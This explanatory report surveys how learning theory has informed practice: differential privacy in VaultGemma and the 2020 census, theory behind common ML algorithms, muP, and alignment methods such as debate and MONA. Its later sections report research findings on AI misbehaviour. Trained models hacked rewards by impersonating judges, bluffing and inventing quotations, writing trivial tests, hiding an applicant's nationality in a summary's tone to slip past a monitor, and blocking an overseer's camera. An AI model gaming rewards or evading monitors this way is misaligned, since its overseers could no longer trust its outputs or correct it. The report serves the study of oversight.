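In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about one in nine billion. Ignoring δ, someone who thought it 50% likely that a particular sequence was in the training data could become at most 88% sure by studying the model.

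Private training favors a small model and very large batches, because a larger batch dilutes the noise. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the average batch contained about 518,000 sequences, and training ran on 2,048 of Google's chips. The report compares the finished model with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model. The scores on tests of school science, everyday reasoning and trivia were as follows:

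| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna report that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

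The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For seven copies of a passage, the combined ε can reach 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna say that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

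Tests of memorization are consistent with this. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million randomly chosen training passages, and it completed none of them from memory. Diwan, Wang and Alabi's *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* instead used passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2, a non-private model with twice as many parameters and the same training data mixture. The guarantee was never meant to cover repeated text, so this result does not contradict it. But a person whose phone number appears on many web pages gets much less protection than a reader might expect from a model described as private.

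Private training also makes models less reliable about facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an existing model further on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than its original training data, and had it write articles on the same subjects. An automatic checker judged 32.9% of the model's claims correct before this further training, 37.7% after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The privately trained models made up false facts in place of those they had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out.

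### The 2020 census

The largest test of differential privacy was the 2020 US census. Federal law makes it a crime to publish census data from which someone could identify an individual's answers. For decades the Census Bureau protected those answers mainly by combining people into groups, withholding some figures, and swapping some households' records between places.

Exact totals can reveal individual answers even when every total covers several people or businesses. *An American privacy emergency*, a 2026 post by Dwork that six colleagues also signed, gives the example of two towns with one brewery and one bottling company each. Suppose published totals show 20 employees at the two companies in the first town, 35 in the second town, 42 at the breweries and 13 at the bottlers. The first town's brewery and the second town's bottler, which are publicly owned, have 17 employees together. Adding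 20 and 17 and subtracting 13 gives 24, which is twice the first brewery's staff, so that brewery has 12 employees and the other three numbers follow. If every total contained a little noise, the equations would no longer give exact answers.

The Bureau tried the same kind of attack on its own 2010 tables. It reconstructed a record for every resident, matched the records to commercial databases, and reported that it had correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Johnson and Bowen note in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Bureau used such simulated attacks to show that its older methods were insufficient.

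For the 2020 census, a Bureau team led by chief scientist John Abowd built the TopDown algorithm. It adds noise to tables for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas down to the city block. Then it works down from the nation, adjusting the noisy numbers so that they are whole, never negative, and consistent with the totals above them. The adjustment does not weaken privacy, because it uses only the noisy tables and a few figures that the Bureau publishes exactly, such as state populations. But it does introduce bias, because counts near zero can be adjusted only upward, so small groups tend to come out too large and large ones too small.

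For the data that states use to draw voting districts, the Census Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61 with a δ of one in ten billion. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the theorem guarantees almost nothing in the worst case. The typical privacy loss is far smaller, because an ε computed for such a tiny δ describes extremely rare outputs. Reconstruction attacks also failed on the noisy tables in experiments by the Bureau's researchers, which is more convincing evidence of protection than the ε.

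The Bureau had used smaller values of ε in its test releases, including 12.2 in April 2021, and raised ε partly because data users complained about accuracy. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that early tests made many users fear the results would be unusable. Alabama sued to block the system but later dropped the case, and states drew their districts from the noisy data. A reader's comment on Dwork's post gives an example of the critics' concern. The 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York, and the public cannot tell whether they are real or a product of the noise.

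Some demographers also doubted the threat. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that most of the matches in the Bureau's experiment would have occurred by chance, and compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. Abowd and colleagues replied in 2023 that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct. In those blocks, the attack also inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, far better than guessing, for 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbors. This answers the objection about chance for these people, who have the most reason to worry about exposure. It leaves open whether the protection was worth the loss of accuracy, which is a policy question.

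In June 2026 the Trump administration decided against noise, at least for now. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibits the Bureau from adding random values to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead publish less detailed figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. In a statement quoted by NPR, a department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics. The Population Association of America and four other organizations replied in *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the result would be less privacy, less usable data, or both.

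The order does not change the 2020 results. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the agency plans to release sample data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, expects most political mapmakers to find the less detailed data unusable. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials conceded in August that they could no longer publish some data they used to release. A new administration could revoke the order before 2030.

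### Gaps between the proof and the code

Small departures from the proof can break differential privacy's guarantee. The theory uses real numbers, for example, but computers round them to limited precision. In 2012 Ilya Mironov, later a co-author of the DP-SGD paper, showed that this rounding can leak information about the true value. Adding computer-generated noise to 10 can produce some results that adding it to 11 never does. An attacker who sees one of those results knows that the true value was not 11, and no finite ε allows such certainty. Programmers can avoid this by drawing whole-number noise with exact arithmetic, as the Census Bureau did for the 2020 census.

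Ordinary bugs are more common, and they are hard to notice because a program that adds too little noise runs normally and gives more accurate results. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a program that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping instead of after. With a clipping threshold of C = 4 and a batch of 600, one example should change the average by at most 4/600. In the faulty program, a gradient of length 100 is first divided down to 0.17, which is below the threshold, so clipping leaves it unchanged. That example can then change the average by 25 times as much as the noise is meant to hide.

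Auditing can find such faults. The auditor trains many models, some with a specially chosen example and some without, and tries to tell which is which. If a program really has ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the models trained without the example can catch at most about 2.7% of those trained with it. If the test catches 20%, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, and the claim is false. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) reports an audit that showed, with 99.9999999% confidence, that an open-source training program did not meet its claimed guarantee. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sorts most violations into four kinds: private data leaking into steps that should not depend on it, wrong calculations of how much one person can change a result, wrong amounts of noise, and errors in the basic routines. The library that supplied parts for VaultGemma's training now includes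 auditing tools, according to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*. Passing an audit does not prove that a program is correct, because a better attack might still succeed.

A third gap, visible from the start, was in how batches are chosen. The analysis of DP-SGD assumes that each example enters each batch independently, which is called Poisson sampling. But Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that in practice they shuffled the data and split it into batches, for efficiency. In each pass through the data, a shuffled example appears in exactly one batch, so its place in one batch rules it out of the others, and the proof no longer applies.

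For years, many developers shuffled their training data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proved that the true guarantee can be substantially weaker. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to training with several passes and gave an efficient way to do Poisson sampling by padding or trimming batches to a fixed size. Google first loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches, then switched to this method, so the reported ε matches how the program samples. Shuffling remains common in large systems, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026).

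### Why this guarantee held up better than most

Differential privacy is the clearest of the nine cases in which theory has served as a guarantee in deployed systems. One reason is that its assumptions are about the program, not the data. Engineers control the clipping, noise and sampling that differential privacy depends on, but they can rarely ensure that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones, as a PAC bound requires. The Decision Service, Microsoft's contextual bandit system, benefited in the same way by randomizing its choices and recording the probabilities.

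Another reason is that privacy guarantees compose, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Engineers can therefore prove that one small step is private, repeat it 100,000 times and still report an overall ε. By contrast, confidence bounds for a single bandit did not combine into a useful guarantee for a whole game tree, because the payoffs at one level depended on the choices below it.

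The definition is also short enough for people outside the field to put in a contract or policy. That makes different systems look more comparable than they are, since an ε of 2 per sequence is a very different guarantee from an ε of 2 per person.

Finally, some institutions needed a guarantee of this kind. The Census Bureau had a legal duty of confidentiality and used differential privacy for a map of commuting patterns by 2008, two years after the definition appeared. Companies that train on personal data have a similar need, though a weaker legal obligation. This demand may be the least secure of the reasons, since the Department of Commerce's order ended the method's largest public use even though it was not based on any error in the theorem.

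## What did theory contribute in these cases, and were the algorithms possible without it?

Theory played some part in all nine cases, but engineers rarely used a theorem's algorithm unchanged.

| Case | Theoretical source | What engineers kept | What they changed | Role of theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory of capacity | The widest margin, kernels | Allowed training errors, at a price set by testing | Inspiration, later justification |
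| Boosting | A question about weak learners; a regret bound | Simple trees added one at a time to correct current errors | The loss, the size of each step, the stopping rule | Inspiration, later justification |
| Adaptive optimizers | Regret bounds for convex losses | A separate step size for each weight | A moving average instead of a sum; momentum | Inspiration for AdaGrad, justification for Adam |
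| Confidence-bound tree search | UCB1's regret bound | A bonus for moves tried seldom | The bonus formula; a neural network's predictions | Inspiration, later justification |
| Thompson sampling | Bayes' rule; regret bounds only much later | Random choice by the chance of being best | Batch updates, approximate distributions, less exploration | Justification |
| Contextual bandits and off-policy evaluation | Confidence bounds for linear rewards; survey statistics | Random choices with logged probabilities | Often simple random exploration instead of confidence bounds | Inspiration; guarantee for off-policy estimates |
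| Exploration bonuses | PAC-MDP bounds | A bonus that shrinks with the square root of a count | Estimated counts; a bonus size set by testing | Inspiration |
| KL-regularized policy optimization | The policy-improvement theorem; a formula for the best penalized policy | Small updates | Clipping instead of a divergence limit | Inspiration for PPO and DPO, justification for the penalty toward a fixed model |
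| Differential privacy | The 2006 definition and its composition rules | Clipping, noise, a running total of privacy loss | Large values of ε; often shuffling instead of independent sampling | Inspiration and guarantee |

In eight of the nine rows, some of the theory came before the method that engineers now use. The exception is Thompson sampling, whose first strong regret bounds came 78 years after the algorithm. Even in those eight, the theorem that best explains the method often came later. For example, a bound that properly covers the support vector machine's margin appeared six years after the algorithm.

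Only two rows contain a theorem that both applies to deployed systems and gives their users useful information. The differential privacy theorem applies if the program samples data and adds noise as the proof assumes. The off-policy evaluation theorem applies if the site chose actions at random with the probabilities in its log. Margin bounds for support vector machines also hold whenever the examples are independent draws from one source, but they are usually too loose to guarantee anything.

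Engineers mostly took the form of a rule from theory, such as which quantities to track. In every row, they set at least one number by trial because the theory gave no value or an impractical one. Even for a problem with 100 states, the theorem about exploration bonuses requires a bonus thousands of times larger than the one researchers chose for Atari games. In differential privacy, engineers also tune the clipping limit by trial, but the proof determines the amount of noise relative to that limit once they have chosen ε, δ, the batch size and the number of training steps.

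### Would the algorithms exist anyway?

We can't rerun history without a theorem to see which algorithms would still have been invented. The blog post *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* asks which parts of a cellphone would exist without the theory of relativity, and how biology would differ if Darwin's discovery had come 50 years later.

If people reached an algorithm without using a theorem, that is some evidence that the theorem wasn't necessary. Thompson and several later researchers arrived at Thompson sampling without a regret bound. Two physicists had their own widest-margin algorithm, and Vapnik developed his before his theory of capacity. The theory may still have mattered for the support vector machine, because it gave researchers a reason to try a billion features on a few thousand examples.

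It is harder to tell whether adaptive optimizers needed theory. Two groups found AdaGrad in the same year, both by minimizing a regret bound, so the theory may have been necessary even though neither group was. But Hinton presented RMSProp in his course as a version of Rprop, a rule from the 1990s that uses only the sign of each gradient. Someone could probably have developed Adam from RMSProp without AdaGrad.

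Theory seems to have been hardest to do without in boosting, direct preference optimization (DPO) and differential privacy. In boosting, researchers reweighted examples to answer a question that came from the PAC model, and a regret bound supplied the rule for the weights. DPO's loss function was derived by rearranging a theorem. Survey researchers had used random answers to protect people's privacy since the 1960s, but without a definition of privacy loss they could not add it up over thousands of computations.

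Rediscoveries are imperfect evidence about whether an algorithm was possible without theory. The published record undercounts them, because a researcher who finds that an idea is already known may never publish it. Some apparent rediscoveries may also not be independent, since someone who has never read a theorem may have picked up its main idea from colleagues.

### Advances made largely without theory

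All nine methods have some connection to learning theory, so they cannot show how often progress depends on it. Several of the most important advances in neural networks owed little to theorems:

- **ReLU** is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Networks that used it trained faster than those with smoother units.
- **Dropout** switches off randomly chosen units during training.
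- **Batch normalization** rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread in the current batch.
- **Residual networks** add the input of a group of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.
- **Transformers**, the basis of current language models, use learned weights to combine information from different positions in a text.

Inventors often had informal reasons for these algorithms, some of them doubtful. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) examines the claim that batch normalization works by reducing "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of values inside the network. The original paper never specified how to measure this change, and another paper described the explanation as well known, though later work suggests it may be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt prefer the dropout paper,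 which keeps its speculation about a link to sexual reproduction in a section labeled as motivation.

A typical language model today is a transformer with residual connections and some form of normalization, trained with a relative of Adam. Theory has contributed more to how training changes the weights than to the network's design.

### The random-labels experiment

Theory has also encouraged a wrong expectation. Classical bounds gave researchers reason to think that a network with far more weights than training examples would overfit unless something restrained it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained standard networks on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained again. The results for a network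 with 1.6 million weights were as follows:

| Training labels | Restraints used in training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Randomly cropped images and weight decay | 100% | 89.1% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.8% |

Cropping and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, helped somewhat, but the network did well without either. The network took only modestly longer to learn random labels. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels.

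The gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. As with Dziugaite and Roy's digit classifier, a bound that depends only on the type of network must allow for the larger gap. Rademacher complexity, a common alternative to the VC dimension, measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so the resulting bound allows any error rate. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

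*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains that training is not limited to a simple part of the class, because simple classifiers could not have fitted the random labels and the training error would have been high. The classical theorems remain true, and the experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the network found by training, like the one Dziugaite and Roy computed.

### Tuning a large model on a small one

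A different kind of theory has recently changed how companies train large models. Engineers choose hyperparameters, such as the step size, before training starts. They can try many values on a small model, but a single run of a large one may cost too much to repeat. Copying the best values from the small model often fails because the best values depend on width, the number of units in a layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best step size for a simple image classifier shifted roughly tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192.

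A tiny network shows why a gradient step can change the output more as width grows. Let f(x) = (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights and n is the width. In the usual setup, the entries of U are typically about 1 in size and those of V about 1/√n. One gradient step with a step size of 1 changes V to V + θU and U to U + θV, where θ depends on the training example. The new output includes the term θ(U·U)x, which is about nθx because U·U is a sum of n squares. For the same θ and x, this term is about 32 times as large at width 8,192 as at width 256.

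If the entries of V instead start at a typical size of 1/n, and the step size is n for U and 1/n for V, the main changes to the output are (θ/n)(U·U)x and nθ(V·V)x. Each is about θx at any width.

The same reasoning, applied to every layer, gives a set of rules called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. Under these rules, the best step size stays nearly constant as the network gets wider. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists their paper among its references without discussing it, so the company may have used the method.

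Still, the theory describes networks of infinite width, so it does not guarantee that the method will work on real ones, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that it does not fully account for how well the method works on them. Yang and colleagues had theoretical support for copying settings across widths, but only experimental support for copying them across depths, batch sizes and training times. They also excluded weight decay from the settings that transfer.

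Weight decay has since turned out to be important for transferring learning rates. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calls μP a cornerstone of efficient large-scale training, but finds that its assumptions can fail when batches are large relative to the width. In that case, good transfer depends on scaling weight decay separately from the step size. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust weight decay.

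Engineers may not need all of μP either. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tested the differences between μP and the usual setup. Changing only the step size of the embedding layer, which converts tokens to numbers, made the usual setup transfer about as well as μP. The theory led engineers to examine how each layer's step size should scale, but they may end up using a much simpler rule.

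### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an earlier paper on kernel machines. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, because it relied on tricks that worked but that few people understood.

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. His strongest argument was that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics, because theorists seldom study a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also blamed the long neglect of neural networks on the demand for guarantees. He compared using only methods with a good theory to looking under a streetlight for keys lost somewhere else.

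Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, replied that they wanted better experiments more than new theorems, and that they were not asking anyone to slow down. Their best argument was that the parts of a system depend on each other. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so switching to a faster optimizer may give worse results on new data. Changing the order in which a computer adds numbers can also lead training to a very different solution. Without controlled experiments, engineers cannot tell which parts of a working system they can safely change.

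*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's blog post, concedes that LeCun is right about practical goals, but argues that people who want to understand the subject can sensibly start with what they can already analyze and extend their analysis from there.

LeCun's history fits the five advances above better than it fits the nine cases, most of which began with some theory. It also isn't an argument against the request for better experiments, which his own airplane example supports. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the Wright brothers systematically measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel before a full theory existed. The tests that traced much of PPO's advantage to unadvertised details in its code were similar experiments.

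### Decorative theorems and useful ones

A paper may contain a theorem that contributed nothing to its algorithm. Lipton and Steinhardt call the general problem "mathiness", a mixture of formal and informal claims that makes weak arguments look rigorous. Their main example is the convergence theorem in the Adam paper, which is false and which they call perhaps unnecessary in a paper about non-convex problems. Engineers kept using Adam after the error was found, so they were evidently not relying on the theorem. Lipton recalls an experienced researcher advising him to add equations to a paper to impress reviewers. Steinhardt admits that one of his own papers includes a theoretical discussion of limited relevance.

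Their argument is a reason not to measure theory's influence by counting theorems, but the theorems can still be useful. For example, the search for conditions under which Adam converges led to the practical advice to raise β₂ when batches are small.

Other theory fails to reach engineers because it is hard to use. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, attributes the limited adoption of μP to its difficult mathematics and implementation, and published a practical guide with the chip company Cerebras. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, argues in *When is theory useful in practice?* that even good research meant to help people train models often fails to do so because of how researchers scope, frame and design it.

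*Position* gives a more specific standard, which is that a useful theory should let engineers predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, can already predict a model's loss before training ends. Laboratories use them to plan runs and to notice early when one is failing.

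Biderman and colleagues also describe researchers' prediction that models would be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Worst-case bounds on error seldom give engineers predictions they can test this way, but μP does, because they can train models of several widths and check whether the best step size changes.

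## Which alignment methods drawn from theory have been tried on real models?

Researchers have tried three alignment methods from theory on real models: debate, in which two models argue in front of a weaker judge; myopic training with approval, which rewards a model for one step at a time; and a measure from singular learning theory of how complex a trained network is. Theorists have also justified a technique that developers already used, the KL penalty in human-feedback training. For each method, it matters what the theorems prove, whether the experiments meet the theorems' assumptions, and whether any developer uses it in production.

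### Debate and complexity classes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models in a zero-sum debate over a question, with a person judging which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

To see how much such a game could achieve, they replaced the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This judge can answer questions in the class P by itself. It can settle those in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by checking one model's answer. Each further round of argument adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP. If the number of rounds can grow with the question's length and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle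 any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose the judge wants to know how many primes there are below a trillion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 40 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

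"AI safety via debate" proposes having two AI systems argue before a judge. The paper calls its theoretical results "analogies only". Its proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so in a debate about how many primes there are in a range, for example, both must be able to count them. The paper's one machine learning experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a classifier, which identified 88.9% of the digits correctly from six pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

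Later theorems account for limits on the debaters' computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The drawback is that the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, so they can no longer narrow the debate to one disputed point.

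Zooming in on subclaims is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know that one must be false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles to address this. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and continue the debate there. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

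They proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover also wins, but only if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument that needs 100 independent steps to be true is not stable, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. As with Adam, the first version of the main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 version fixes it with a different definition of stability.

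### Language models as debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two language models a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but saw three rounds of argument with verified quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

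| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was 92.5% accurate. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

When the judge can't see the story, debate becomes partly a way of finding quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and other subjects where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks with a hidden text, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

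*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its tests, a critic commented on a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem, and a judge decided whether the answer was right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models and had no effect for two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

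These experiments were far from meeting the theorems' conditions. The guarantees hold only after training has brought both debaters close to their best play, as Kenton and colleagues pointed out, but these debaters had only received instructions. They also exchanged only a few short speeches, whereas in theory debate is powerful because it narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it without error. None of the experiments used the prover–estimator rules.

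Real judges also make mistakes that the theory leaves out when it models the judge as a reliable program. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. People chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a real gain but still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it.

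### Training by debate

Google DeepMind came closer to the theory by training the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, then criticized it in a second role. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, and the critic's was the remaining share. The correct answers were used only to measure the result, not in training.

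Without a critic, the model learned reward hacking, earning a high reward through behavior the designers did not want. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers. The stable accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

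This success depended on a 150-word limit, a rule that did not come from any theorem. In early runs without it, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long text. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge. With a weaker judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often believed it. A rebuttal round made up for part of the weakness. So the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie did not hold by itself here, and engineers had to design the game to favor honest argument.

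The two roles seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, but either may not have reached its best play. Debate also needed more training steps than the simpler method. This was a research run, and none of these papers reports a developer using debate in production.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Reward hacking is hardest to notice when a model spreads it over several steps that each look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also from Google DeepMind, proposed a way to remove the incentive for this. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks each action for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA picks the action a in state s that maximizes

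reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

and ignores later rewards, which amounts to a discount factor γ of zero. The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

The MONA theorem uses a diagram of which quantities influence which others. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if controlling it could raise the agent's score. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only for the current state, reward and approval. The proof is short because the MONA agent's objective leaves out later rewards. The theorem does not rule out single-step hacks or attempts to mislead the overseer about that step. It also covers only the incentives from MONA training, so a model could still carry out a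 longer scheme because of habits it acquired earlier.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, two with Gemini 1.5 Flash and one with a simple program in a grid world.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests that were trivial to pass | Earned less reward but did better on hidden tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary's tone | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
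| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, nationality always predicted the answer that earned the reward, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality flagged nothing. MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. For the camera task, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that a neural network hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and never under MONA.

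The method works only if the approval does not depend on the action's actual outcome. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of letting a frozen model finish the loan task, and hacking returned. Engineers can control this condition, as they can control the noise in differential privacy, but they need an overseer whose forecasts are good enough to learn from. Heath trained classifiers to give the approval in the camera task. The best run had no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. It ran for 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent may have learned too little, and the result does not settle whether learned approval is safe.

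MONA can also reduce performance. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who did not understand such a move would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems this way because they thought people could still detect and correct reward hacking in them. Neither paper reports any use in production.

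### A complexity measure from singular learning theory

Two networks can have the same training loss and yet have learned different algorithms. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to tell some of them apart. In classical statistics, a Bayesian comparison of models scores each one by

n·L + (d/2)·ln n,

where n is the number of examples, L the loss and d the number of parameters, and the lowest score wins. The formula assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different model. Neural networks violate this, since whole surfaces of weights can compute the same function. Watanabe proved that for such models a number λ, the learning coefficient, replaces d/2, and it is often much smaller.

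The coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the tolerance for error gets stricter. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with two weights each. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², halving the tolerance halves the area of the region, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the tolerance has to become 16 times stricter to halve the area, and λ is ¼. The second solution needs less precision, so it counts as simpler.

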